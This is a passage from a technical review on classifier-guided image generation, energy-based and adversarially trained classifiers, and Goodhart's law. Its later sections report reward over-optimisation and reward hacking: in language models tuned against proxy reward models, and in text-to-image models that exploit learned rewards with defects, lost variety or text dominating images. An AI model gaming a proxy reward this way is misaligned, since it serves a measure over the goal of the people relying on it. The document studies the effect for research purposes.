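Precision keeps rising as guidance gets stronger, so by this measure guidance doesn't push images out of the region of real ones, but recall falls by 40%. On CIFAR-10, FID improved from 7.67 without guidance to 7.58 at a strength of 0.125, then worsened to 7.79 at 0.5. These differences are small, but the standard classifier's FID also improved and then worsened.

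### Diffusion that starts from a photograph

Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, used guided diffusion to change the class of a photograph while altering as little else as possible. They added noise to the photograph until it was halfway along the diffusion model's path to pure noise, then ran the model back from there. This keeps the broad layout but lets the model redraw the object. At each step, they also penalised the image's $\ell_1$ distance from the original photograph.

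They compared this with Boreiko and colleagues' method, direct ascent inside an $\ell_{1.5}$ ball of radius 150, running both on the same robust classifier. To stop unchanged photographs from getting a good FID, they divided the classes into two groups, always changed images from one group into classes of the other, and compared the results with real images of the target group. FID was 17.6 for diffusion, 25.6 for direct ascent and 41.5 for the unaltered photographs. The diffusion images had moved almost twice as far, an average Euclidean distance of 48 against 26, so distance alone is a poor guide to realism when the methods differ.

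Twenty researchers also judged the images. They saw meaningful features of the target class in 62.0% of the diffusion images and 48.4% of the direct-ascent images, and rated 34.7% and 24.6% as realistic, respectively. An adapted version of Blended Diffusion, an earlier diffusion method, had the highest share rated realistic, at 52.2%, but its images often looked real because they had not changed class. When it made larger changes, the colours were often too bright, so using a generator does not guarantee that colours won't be exaggerated. Some of these images also resembled neither the original nor a realistic member of the target class.

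Guidance from a standard classifier made little visible difference to the photographs. Augustin and colleagues solved this by combining its gradient with a robust classifier's. If the robust gradient is more than 30° from the standard one, they rotate it until the angle is exactly 30°. Moving the image in this direction still raises the standard classifier's score because the angle is below 90°. At 30°, only a quarter of the direction's squared length comes from the robust gradient, but that was enough to produce clear class features. With angles of 15° or less, these features were often missing.

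The method takes about three minutes for a batch of six images, or five with the combined gradient. Some results are blurred, and changes between very different objects can fail. More seriously, the diffusion model doesn't correct what the classifier has learnt, and a learned prior can make the classifier's mistakes look more convincing. Many training photographs of tench show an angler holding the fish, so guidance towards "tench" added human faces and hands. Guidance towards "bee" added flowers without a bee.

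Augustin and colleagues want to see these mistakes because they aim to explain the classifier. Fel and colleagues object to learned priors in general for this purpose, since it is hard to tell which parts of a picture come from the classifier and which from the generator.

### Perceptual geodesics

A generator can also restrict the search to images that it can make. The ascent then changes only the generator's input, a short list of numbers called a latent code. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, published in 2026, shows that this restriction is not enough to keep images realistic. Latent ascent on a standard classifier of cats, dogs and wild animals often produced distorted or adversarial images, with an FID of 25.4. With a robust classifier, FID improved to 13.2, but irregular fur and misshapen ears remained.

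The paper's own method searches for a whole path of images. One end is the original photograph and the other starts as a real photograph of the target class. The first stage makes the path as smooth as possible according to a separate robust network, by minimising

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i}\sum_{k} \frac{w_k}{\delta t}\,\big\lVert h_k(g(z_{i+1})) - h_k(g(z_i)) \big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $z_i$ is the latent code of the $i$-th image on the path, $g$ is the generator, $h_k$ gives the activations of the robust network's $k$-th chosen layer, $w_k$ is that layer's weight, and $\delta t$ is the spacing between points. The path approximates a geodesic, the shortest path when distance is measured in the robust network's features. The second stage no longer fixes the far end of the path, but moves it towards the original while a classification loss keeps it in the target class. Even with a standard classifier,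 this gave an FID of 8.5.

Giving the classifier more weight did not damage realism in the range tested. As its fixed weight rose from 0.0001 to 4, FID improved from 11.8 to 7.4, and the share of images that stayed in the target class rose from 37% to 87%. The images also became much less like the originals. This probably explains part of the improvement, because each run starts from a real photograph of the target class and stays closer to it when it moves less towards the original. All these runs had 300 steps, so realism might still decline in longer runs.

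The method takes 3.4 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor and requires a good generator for the type of image. The robust network also has to be reliable along the whole path. According to the paper, the network's training guarantees this only near its training images. Maximising a class score for too long exposes the same weakness.

### Correcting a flow model

*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* uses a robust classifier to recognise a generator's errors instead of object classes. The generator is a flow model, which turns noise into an image along a learnt path, and small errors along the way make the result imperfect. Running the model backwards from real photographs gives intermediate images from which the forward process would, in principle, recover those photographs. The researchers trained the classifier to distinguish these intermediates from those that arise in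 normal generation. Its gradient then moves a half-finished image towards the intermediates derived from photographs.

On CIFAR-10, one correction improved FID from 4.34 to 3.57, and five improved it to 3.47. Eleven gave 3.48, almost no different from five. Without adversarial training, the classifier's gradients were unstable and extra corrections did not reliably help. A model trained to estimate the gradient of the log-density directly did slightly better, with an FID of 3.45 after one correction, so a robust classifier is useful here but not essential.

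This classifier's score is closer to realism than a class score is, because its training examples include the generator's own imperfect images.

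## Can a classifier be trained to withstand long ascent?

Object classifiers can learn from the errors of ascent, just as the classifier that corrects flow models learns from the generator's errors. During training, researchers run the ascent, collect the images it produces, and adjust the weights so that the model scores these images low and real photographs high. Once an unreal image's score has fallen, the next run has to end somewhere else. In the one-dimensional example, if a run reached $x = 10$, training would lower the "dog" score there. After enough rounds, the score would slope back down beyond the real dogs instead of rising forever.

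Ordinary adversarial training also attacks the network being trained, but only within a small ball around each photograph. The newer methods let the training ascent start elsewhere, and most let it go much further.

### Joint energy-based models

Grathwohl and colleagues, who proposed reading logits as energies, also trained classifiers on that basis. Their joint energy-based model (JEM) maximises the likelihood of an image and its label together, which has two parts:

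$$\log p(x,y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x)$$

The first part is ordinary classification. For the second, each update lowers the energy $E(x)$ of training images and raises the energy of images sampled from the model. Once the samples have the same distribution as the training images, the two changes cancel out.

For each weight update, the researchers made samples with 20 noisy gradient steps. They kept a store of 10,000 images and usually continued from one of those, restarting from uniform noise only 5% of the time. An image therefore went through about 400 steps on average, although the weights changed along the way. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, whereas correct Langevin dynamics would need about 1.4 at their step size, so the sampling was close to plain ascent.

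On CIFAR-10, JEM classified 92.9% of test images correctly, compared with 93.6% for the same architecture with ordinary training. The larger problem was that the models regularly diverged during training, and the researchers had to restart them with a lower learning rate or stronger regularisation. *JEM++* (Yang and Ji, 2021) made training faster and more stable, partly by starting the samples from Gaussians fitted to each class.

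Grathwohl and colleagues also tested JEM with ascent from noise, raising the probability of "car" until it passed 0.9. At that point, a standard network's images were still noise, and an adversarially trained network's images were partly structured but unrealistic. JEM's images had visible features of cars, and the researchers concluded that JEM does not confidently classify nonsensical images.

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, could not confirm this. They took images from datasets other than CIFAR-10 and searched within a distance of 1 of each for the version that made JEM most confident. JEM was more confident about a CIFAR-10 test photograph than about one of these altered images in only about 15% of pairs. Ascent that starts only from noise can miss unreal images that lie close to other starting points.

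### Low confidence outside the classes

Augustin and colleagues' own method, RATIO, builds on the noise training of Hein and colleagues. It adds a second attack to adversarial training:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert \le \varepsilon_i} L(z,y)\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{out}}\Big[\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert \le \varepsilon_o} L(z,u)\Big]$$

In the second term, $x$ comes from a collection of other images, and $L(z,u)$ is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability. The attacker looks for a nearby image that makes the network confident, and the trainer then reduces that confidence.

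For CIFAR-10, the other images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a varied collection, and the attacker could move each one by a distance of 1. With a radius of 0.25 around the labelled photographs, RATIO had 93.5% accuracy and 70.5% robust accuracy at distance 0.5, while adversarial training alone had 94.0% and 65.0%. In the test that JEM had failed, RATIO was more confident about the photograph in 84% of pairs, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone.

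A distance of 1 is short compared with the 30 that Santurkar and colleagues allowed for CIFAR-10 generation. But a much larger radius would cause a new problem, because an attacker could turn an unrelated picture into a convincing dog, which the trainer would then teach the network to be unsure about. Augustin and colleagues found that class features already appear at a distance of 1 on CIFAR-10.

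### Learning where the data lie

*Learning Energy-Based Models With Adversarial Training* (Yin, Li and Rohde, 2022) removed the distance limit. Its network has one output, $D(x)$, the probability that an image is real rather than a product of ascent. Each update takes an image from an unrelated collection, raises $D$ with $K$ steps of fixed length, and trains the network to distinguish the result from real images. The method uses no class labels.

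A short argument shows what this training would achieve if the ascent were perfect. Suppose it always finds the highest value of $D$ anywhere, called $M$. The quantity that the trainer maximises is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\log D(x)] + \log(1-M) \;\le\; \log M + \log(1-M) \;\le\; -\log 4$$

The first inequality holds because no real image can score above $M$, and the second because $M(1-M)$ is at most ¼. The trainer reaches the upper limit only if $M$ is ½ and every real image also scores ½. The best possible $D$ therefore gives all real images the same score, and no other image scores higher.

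A class score gives no such guarantee. However, the result allows ties, so an unreal image may also score exactly ½. The network learns only which images can occur (the support of the data), not how common each one is.

In practice, the ascent finds only some of the peaks, as Yin and colleagues showed in a two-dimensional simulation. Training removed the false peaks when the starting points covered the whole square, but when they all lay in one corner, false peaks survived elsewhere because no run had reached them. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10, where the most varied collection of starting images gave the best FID.

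FID on CIFAR-10 also improved as the training ascent was lengthened from $K = 5$ steps to 15 and then to 25. Long ascents make each update slower, so Yin and colleagues increased $K$ gradually, which gave good results sooner than using 25 steps from the start. Their final FID was 13.2.

Training at first failed on photographs of faces at 256 × 256 pixels. Within a few hundred updates, the network could separate real images from ascended ones perfectly, but the ascended ones had barely changed and showed no facial features. The network had probably found a few simple cues that separated the two sets but gave the ascent no useful direction. Penalising steep gradients at real images solved the problem.

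### Dual Adversarial Training

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, combined this approach with an object classifier. Dual Adversarial Training (DAT) adds two losses. One is the usual adversarial training loss on labelled photographs. The other is

$$L_{\text{BCE}} = -\log \sigma(-E(x)) - \log\big(1-\sigma(-E(x_T))\big), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

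where $x$ is a real image, $x_T$ is a product of ascent, and $E$ is the energy computed from all the logits. One update goes as follows.

1. Choose a random class and a picture from an unrelated collection.
2. Raise the logit of that class for up to $T$ steps of fixed length, with no limit on distance. This gives $x_T$.
3. Attack a labelled photograph within the usual small ball.
4. Adjust the weights to classify the attacked photograph correctly, lower the energy of real images and raise the energy of $x_T$.

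The second loss controls the common level of the logits, which cross-entropy does not constrain. Yin and colleagues prove that, with a perfect ascent, unlimited data and a flexible enough network, each logit of a real image equals the log-probability of that class. The correct logit of a clearly labelled photograph is then 0. No image, real or generated, has a logit above 0, so raising a logit would no longer favour caricatures over photographs.

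A real ascent has a limited number of steps, so the proof does not fully describe the trained networks. Yin and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest that it may help by making the images more varied, since a perfect ascent could send many starting images to the same place.

Yin and colleagues attribute JEM's instability to three causes, and DAT addresses each one:

- JEM's energies can grow without limit. In DAT, the gradient of the second loss fades when an energy becomes extreme in the desired direction.
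- Langevin sampling is sensitive to the step size and the noise. DAT uses steps of fixed length without noise.
- The energy function needs a penalty to keep its gradients small. The adversarial training loss already does this. In a test on ImageNet, gradients stayed bounded with that loss and grew by orders of magnitude when ordinary classification replaced it.

Training has two stages. The first is standard adversarial training, so an existing robust classifier can be used. The second adds the new loss and freezes batch normalisation (a layer that rescales activations using statistics of the current batch), which otherwise made training oscillate. On ImageNet, the second stage took between 0.4 and 1.1 passes through the data.

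### ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels

The table compares networks after standard adversarial training and after DAT. Robust accuracy is measured against attacks of Euclidean size 3.

| Network | Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID | IS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 64.9% | 40.0% | 15.1 | 286 |
| ResNet-50 | DAT, $T=15$ | 61.3% | 40.0% | 6.9 | 323 |
| ResNet-50 | DAT, $T=30$ | 56.0% | 37.1% | 5.3 | 319 |
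| Wide ResNet-50-4 | Adversarial | 71.3% | 45.9% | 37.3 | 260 |
| Wide ResNet-50-4 | DAT, $T=30$ | 64.5% | 45.8% | 6.2 | 341 |
| Wide ResNet-50-4 | DAT, $T=65$ | 58.8% | 40.7% | 4.9 | 358 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Adversarial | 78.3% | 33.4% | 44.5 | 27 |
| ConvNeXt-L | DAT, $T=110$ | 75.8% | 56.4% | 3.3 | 310 |

DAT's best FID, 3.29, is nearly the same as the 3.30 of VAR-d16, an autoregressive model, which generates an image part by part. It is also better than the scores of two well-known diffusion models, ADM-G (4.59) and LDM-4-G (3.60), and DAT produces images about 29 times faster than ADM-G and 5 times faster than LDM-4-G. Other generators still score better, including the diffusion model DiT-XL/2-G (2.27) and the larger autoregressive model VAR-d30-re (1.73).

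For the two ResNets, longer training ascents improved FID but reduced accuracy. The wide ResNet lost 12.5 percentage points of accuracy at $T=65$. The same trade-off appeared on a smaller scale on CIFAR-10, where going from 40 to 50 steps improved FID from 9.1 to 7.6 but reduced accuracy from 91.9% to 90.7% and robust accuracy from 75.8% to 74.7%. Yin and colleagues suggest that the features that generate good images are not always those that best resist attacks.

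Most of ConvNeXt-L's apparent gain in robustness comes from the choice of test. Its first training stage used attacks that limit the change to each pixel, while the table uses attacks that limit the Euclidean size of the change to the whole image. When Yin and colleagues kept the per-pixel limit throughout training and tested against it, robust accuracy fell slightly, from 59.4% to 57.9%, and FID was 4.1. The images from this version were grainy and had scattered bright pixels, which the FID barely reflects.

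The second stage is so short that it adds only moderately to the total computation. For ConvNeXt-L, one update in that stage takes up to 33 times as much computation as an ordinary adversarial update, but the whole training takes at most 1.36 times as much. The second stage took 20 hours on eight high-end graphics processors.

Some of the realism comes from the starting images, which are real photographs from another collection. Yin and colleagues note that parts of the original background can remain in the results, so they also trained and sampled a CIFAR-10 model with uniform noise as the starting point. Its FID was 12.0, worse than the 7.6 from photographs but far better than the 28.4 of standard adversarial training from photographs. Much of the improvement therefore comes from the new training.

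The wide ResNet's IS of 358 is a reason for caution because it is higher than the 331.9 that Santurkar and colleagues reported for real ImageNet photographs, which could be a sign of exaggerated class features. However, the two figures come from different set-ups, and VAR-d30-re also scores above the photographs, at 350. Yin and colleagues think DAT's high IS probably comes from maximising the classifier's confidence directly.

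### Does the peak disappear?

If DAT had removed the peak in image quality, longer sampling would do no harm. Yin and colleagues searched for the best number of sampling steps for each model, though they do not plot FID against the number of steps. The table shows the numbers they chose, with path lengths calculated from the step sizes. For DAT, it uses the models with the longest training ascent.

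| Dataset and network | Best steps, adversarial training | Best steps, DAT | Longest path in DAT training | Path of best DAT run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 22 | 35 | 5 | 7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 15 | 33 | 5 | 6.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 13 | 14 | 60 | 112 |
| ImageNet, Wide ResNet-50-4 | 11 | 19 | 130 | 152 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 0 | 36 | 330 | 288 |

For most networks, DAT moved the best stopping point later. For ResNet-50 it hardly moved, but the FID at that point improved from 15.1 to 5.3. For ConvNeXt-L after adversarial training alone, the best number of steps was zero, meaning the unaltered starting photographs had a better FID than any images the search produced by ascent.

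In four of the five cases, the best sampling path was longer than any path in training, so quality doesn't collapse as soon as a run passes the length the model was trained on. But the sampling steps were longer than the training steps, and long steps may zigzag more, so the images may not have moved further from their starting points than images did in training.

Even with a nearly ideal score, images can get worse after a certain number of steps. In theory, real images form a plateau where no direction raises the score. Fixed-length steps cannot settle there because they do not shrink with the gradient. On ImageNet, each sampling step had a length of 8, more than twice the size of the attacks in the robustness test. Repeating the sampling with shrinking steps for thousands of iterations would help distinguish overshooting from false peaks in the score.

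RATIO, which attacks other images only within a small radius, had a less consistent effect. In Yin and colleagues' comparison, its best number of steps on CIFAR-10 was 31, compared with 22 for adversarial training, and its FID was 22.0, compared with 28.4. On CIFAR-100, its best number of steps was 14, compared with 15 for adversarial training, and its FID was slightly worse.

### EB-JDAT

Jiang and colleagues, whose energy comparisons showed that adversarial training and JEM have different strengths, tried to combine them. Their method, EB-JDAT (2026), aims to give photographs, attacked photographs and generated images similar energies. It models all three parts of

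$$p(x, \tilde x, y) = p(y \mid \tilde x, x)\; p(\tilde x \mid x)\; p(x)$$

where $\tilde x$ is an attacked version of $x$. The first factor is robust classification and the last uses JEM's sampling. For the middle factor, an attacker takes five steps to raise the energy of a photograph, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255, and the trainer then reduces the difference in energy between the two versions.

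On CIFAR-10, the best version had an accuracy of 90.4%, an FID of 27.4 and a robust accuracy of 66.12% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. (The paper's introduction gives 68.76% for AutoAttack, but the results table lists that figure under a weaker attack.) Networks trained on a million or more synthetic images reached a robust accuracy of 61 to 63%. Jiang and colleagues estimate that training such a network takes at least 1,400 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 67 for EB-JDAT.

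An ablation suggests that long sampling runs contributed little to image quality. With robust classification alone, training collapsed after 41 passes through the data and FID was 173.5. Adding the energy term for attacked photographs lowered FID to 42.6, and adding the generated images lowered it only slightly further, to 39.7. Because the 173.5 comes from a collapsed model, the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the attacked photographs.

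EB-JDAT's images are much less realistic than DAT's by FID. The two papers measure robustness under different limits, so their robust accuracies are not comparable. Jiang and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet classes at 64 × 64 pixels, and they say training on more complex images remains difficult.

### Still a robust classifier?

DAT and EB-JDAT both produce robust classifiers by the original definition. But the 2019 experiments were striking because nobody had trained the networks to generate images. DAT's second stage trains on images produced by ascent, so its good pictures are weaker evidence about what a network learns from training to resist small attacks.

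DAT can also make a classifier's confidence less reliable. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. With DAT, this error fell from 3.4% to 1.7% on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it rose from 2.7% to 34.7% for the wide ResNet with the longest training ascent. On CIFAR-100, the classifier trained with DAT was more confident about a photograph than about uniform noise in only 40% of pairs, compared with 79% after adversarial training.

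This can happen because the second loss lowers an unreal image's logits as a group but puts little direct constraint on the differences between them. If an unreal image has logits of −10 for "dog" and −20 for "cat", its "dog" logit is far below the 0 of an ideal dog photograph, but its "dog" probability is still 0.99995. On CIFAR-10, energy separated photographs from noise in 99.95% of pairs, while the highest class probability did so in only 89%.

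The choice of score therefore matters even more after DAT. DAT directly discourages high logits on unreal images, and the logit is the score that Yin and colleagues raise when they generate images. Long ascent on the log-probability could still find images whose logits are all low but far apart.

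## Is this an example of Goodhart's law?

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as optimisation destroying the statistical relationship between a goal and the measurable proxy optimised in its place. In long ascent, the goal is an image that looks like a real member of the class, and the proxy is the class score.

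### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of the law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart needs only a noisy proxy. Suppose the proxy $M$ is the goal $G$ plus independent noise $Z$ with mean zero, and both are normally distributed. Anyone who picks a case with a high $M$ also tends to pick one with lucky noise:

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M=m] = \mu + (m-\mu)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

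Here $\mu$ is the average of $G$. If the goal and the noise have equal variance, only half of any gain in the proxy is, on average, a gain in the goal. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) points out that the expected goal still rises whenever the proxy does. Noise of this kind could make an image less convincing than its score suggests, but it can't explain why images get worse as the ascent continues.

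Extremal Goodhart can explain a decline in the images, because optimisation pushes the proxy to values at which its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. The extremal variant fits long ascent best, because the link between score and appearance comes from photographs and images fairly close to them, and long ascent relies on that link for images far from any photograph.

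Manheim and Garrabrant give two causes of extremal Goodhart, and both apply here. One is model insufficiency, when a rule is accurate enough in the observed range but too simple outside it, as when a network extrapolates beyond its training images. The other is a change in regime, when the true relationship differs between regions. In the one-dimensional example, the ideal classifier gives the right probabilities, yet a higher "dog" score means a more typical dog up to $x = 1$ and a less typical one beyond it. Although better training can correct a bad extrapolation, it can't remove this reversal because the reversal exists in the true probabilities.

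Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy directly, bypassing whatever normally links it to the goal. For example, a teacher can raise pupils' grades by altering the records, without improving what the pupils know. In photographs, a dog in front of the camera causes both the "dog" score and the appearance of a dog. Ascent changes the pixels with no dog present. On a standard network, the score rises while the picture hardly changes, so this is almost pure manipulation of the metric. On a robust network, ascent has to change features that people also see, so for a while the appearance improves along with the score.

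The causal variant also covers misleading backgrounds, such as the blue sky that one network seemed to associate with horses. Even in a short run, adding sky raises the "horse" score without adding a horse.

Adversarial Goodhart does not apply to image generation, despite the name "adversarial training", because it requires another agent with different goals. Someone who alters a photograph to fool a company's classifier is such an agent. When people generate images, the same person chooses the score and wants the picture, and maximising the score is a fixed calculation with no goals of its own.

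### The wrong measure from the start?

One objection is that the class score never measured realism, because the classifier was trained only to tell the classes apart. On this view, long ascent simply maximises the wrong quantity. The Bayes argument supports this view, since maximising even a perfect class probability can lead away from typical images. By contrast, a perfect model of human preferences would be safe to maximise, at least by the standard of those preferences.

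Goodhart's original statement is about observed regularities, regardless of what the measure was designed for. In 2018 and 2019, researchers observed that raising a robust classifier's score made images look more like the class, and they used this regularity to generate pictures. It held for fairly short runs from suitable seeds, but it fails when the optimisation goes much further.

Both descriptions are accurate, but the objection matters in practice. If the class score were only a noisy estimate of realism, more labelled photographs would gradually fix the problem. Since the score estimates something other than realism, a more accurate classifier can still have it.

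Optimising an imperfect proxy also doesn't always make the true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Its values are all wrong, but it ranks every output correctly, so optimising it does no harm. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, in which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form occurs depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is very large (the tail of the gap's distribution). The same ascent could show the weak form for one goal, such as ease of recognition, and the strong form for another, such as realism.

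### The measured peak in language models

Researchers have measured the rise and fall most carefully in language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then optimise a language model for the reward model's score. In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured how far this optimisation can go before the answers get worse.

Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised for a proxy's score and tracked the gold score.

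They compared two methods of optimisation. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For both, they measured distance as $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the optimised distribution of answers from the original one. The gold score, set to zero at the start, followed

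$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between methods and reward models. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly over-optimisation cancels it. Setting the derivatives to zero puts the peak at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning.

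With the made-up values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score for best-of-$n$ peaks at 1.25, when $d = 2.5$ and the divergence is 6.25. For this method the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the peak comes at about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers, the gold score falls to 1.16. It would return to zero at $d = 5$, which would require about 200 billion answers.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then found that it held up to 60,000. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the original data. They attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, because the score would keep rising under regressional Goodhart alone. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, which they interpret as greater robustness to optimisation. Penalising the divergence had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping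 early.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that with $M$ preference comparisons and a divergence budget of $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$. In the simplest case of their theoretical upper bound, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the data-limited ceiling by about 8%, so a larger divergence budget helps little without far more data.

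### Why robust classifiers have no such law

In the one-dimensional example, a law of this kind can be written exactly. Move every cat a distance $t$ towards the dogs. The divergence from the starting distribution is $t^2/2$, so $d = t/\sqrt{2}$. If the true score is the average log-density of the moved cats among real dogs, its gain is

$$2t - \tfrac{1}{2}t^2 = d\,(2\sqrt{2} - d)$$

This is the best-of-$n$ formula with $\alpha = 2\sqrt{2}$ and $\beta = 1$. It peaks at $t = 2$, where FID is also best.

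Nobody has agreed on a true score for real images. Realism, ease of recognition and FID can peak at different points in the same run. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by treating one reward model's score as the true score. Researchers could do the same with a network that rates realism, but they would have to trust it on images made by long ascent, where networks are least reliable. An automatic measure can fail badly, as it did when images that did not look realistic got an Inception Score of 986.

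There is no agreed distance either. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares probability distributions, so it suits language models, which give every possible answer a probability. Ascent turns one seed into one image, and the divergence between two different single images is infinite. Computing it for a large set of seeds would require the density of the resulting images in 150,528 dimensions. Euclidean distance is easy to compute, but the same distance can mean a finished picture from one seed and a barely changed one from another.

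Even in language models, the divergence is a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-$n$ did, both to improve the answers and to over-optimise them. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score. This is another reason to compare classifier runs by the target's logit.

### Over-optimised image rewards

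Text-to-image models are a closer comparison because developers now optimise them for learned rewards too. *Reward-Instruct* (2025) counts image classifiers among these rewards, along with models that score how well a picture matches a text.

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) trained Janus-Pro, a text-to-image model, for about 3,000 steps with several rewards. One was HPS, a version of CLIP fine-tuned to predict which images people prefer. Others checked whether the requested objects were present or the picture matched the prompt. Training with HPS produced vivid, over-saturated colours, and scores on other measures collapsed soon after 1,200 steps. Duplicated limbs, overlapping outlines and distorted objects appeared with every reward.

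To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one image that had such defects and one that didn't. HPS gave the clean image the higher score in only 108 pairs, little better than chance. They then built an extra reward, ArtifactReward, by using about 200 example images to tune the instructions given to a vision-language model. It was correct on 161 pairs. The table shows GPT-4o's ratings on a separate set of prompts (higher is better).

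| Janus-Pro size | Reward | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | None | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| 1 billion | HPS | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| 1 billion | HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.576 | 0.547 |
| 7 billion | None | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| 7 billion | HPS | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| 7 billion | HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.661 | 0.582 |

On the larger model, HPS raised aesthetic quality but lowered realism, as one would expect from over-optimisation. On the smaller model it raised both, perhaps because that model's images were much worse to begin with and had more room to improve. The results for duplicated parts are less clear. None of the other rewards meaningfully raised ArtifactReward's score during training, so they failed to remove the defects, but this does not show that those rewards caused them.

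Loss of variety has a simple explanation, which Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, set out. Suppose a model produces several types of image for a prompt, with shares $w_k$ and average rewards $\bar r_k$. Training on the reward of each image separately changes the shares roughly as

$$\frac{dw_k}{dt} = w_k\Big(\bar r_k - \sum_j w_j \bar r_j\Big)$$

Any type with an above-average reward grows at the expense of the others. If two types start with equal shares and rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the better one has 99.3% of the images by $t = 50$. A small preference for one pose or face can therefore eliminate the rest.

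Liu and colleagues found that ordinary reward training led to nearly identical faces and viewpoints. They added a bonus for rare types of image and a stronger limit on changes to the early steps of generation, which fix the layout. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 and a preference reward called PickScore, the average perceptual difference between images was 19% higher than with ordinary reward training, and PickScore was slightly higher too. So a high reward doesn't require this much loss of variety. But the ordinary training run had no penalty for moving away from the original model, which probably made its loss of variety worse.

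More preference data does not remove the problem. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained a reward model on about 5 million human votes. When they optimised FLUX.2-dev, a model with 32 billion parameters, for this reward alone, the reward kept rising while image quality levelled off and then fell. They then added a checklist of what the prompt asks for and, where the prompt calls for it, a penalty for unrequested additions. The table shows how often Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the trained model's image to the original model's, using the best of five saved versions from each run. (All the Ideogram 4 runs also included a reward for correct lettering.)

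| Reward | FLUX.2-dev | Ideogram 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 26.6% |
| Preference and checklist | 58.9% | 40.1% |
| Preference, checklist and penalty | 64.2% | 55.3% |

Training on the preference reward alone made Ideogram 4 much worse, and even the best resulting version of FLUX.2-dev was no better than the original. People also preferred the final version of FLUX.2-dev, trained on the combined rewards, which scored 69 points above the original in blind comparisons on a public leaderboard.

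Ban and colleagues also built detectors for two recurring faults, garbled text and a drift towards photographic style. Rewarding images for passing the detectors gave a win rate of 52.6%, while using the detectors only to cancel the preference reward of faulty images gave 63.5%. A likely reason is that rewarding a pass, unlike cancelling a reward, gives the model another proxy to exploit.

Other rewards distort images in other ways. *GDRO* (2026) describes a model that reached the maximum score for legible text by making the text dominate the picture. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), long training added people nobody asked for and pushed images towards an anime style. Published examples can hide such effects because researchers choose when to stop training. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025), for instance, illustrates two competing methods with images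 from the last version saved before they collapsed.

Over-optimisation is not inevitable, however. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) optimised only the starting noise of SDXL-Turbo, a fast image generator. After 800 training steps, the images kept nearly all their variety and scored higher on two automatic measures of quality. Those measures are also learned proxies, but the result fits the evidence that restricting a search to images a generator can produce helps keep them realistic.

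### Pixels, classifiers and other proxies

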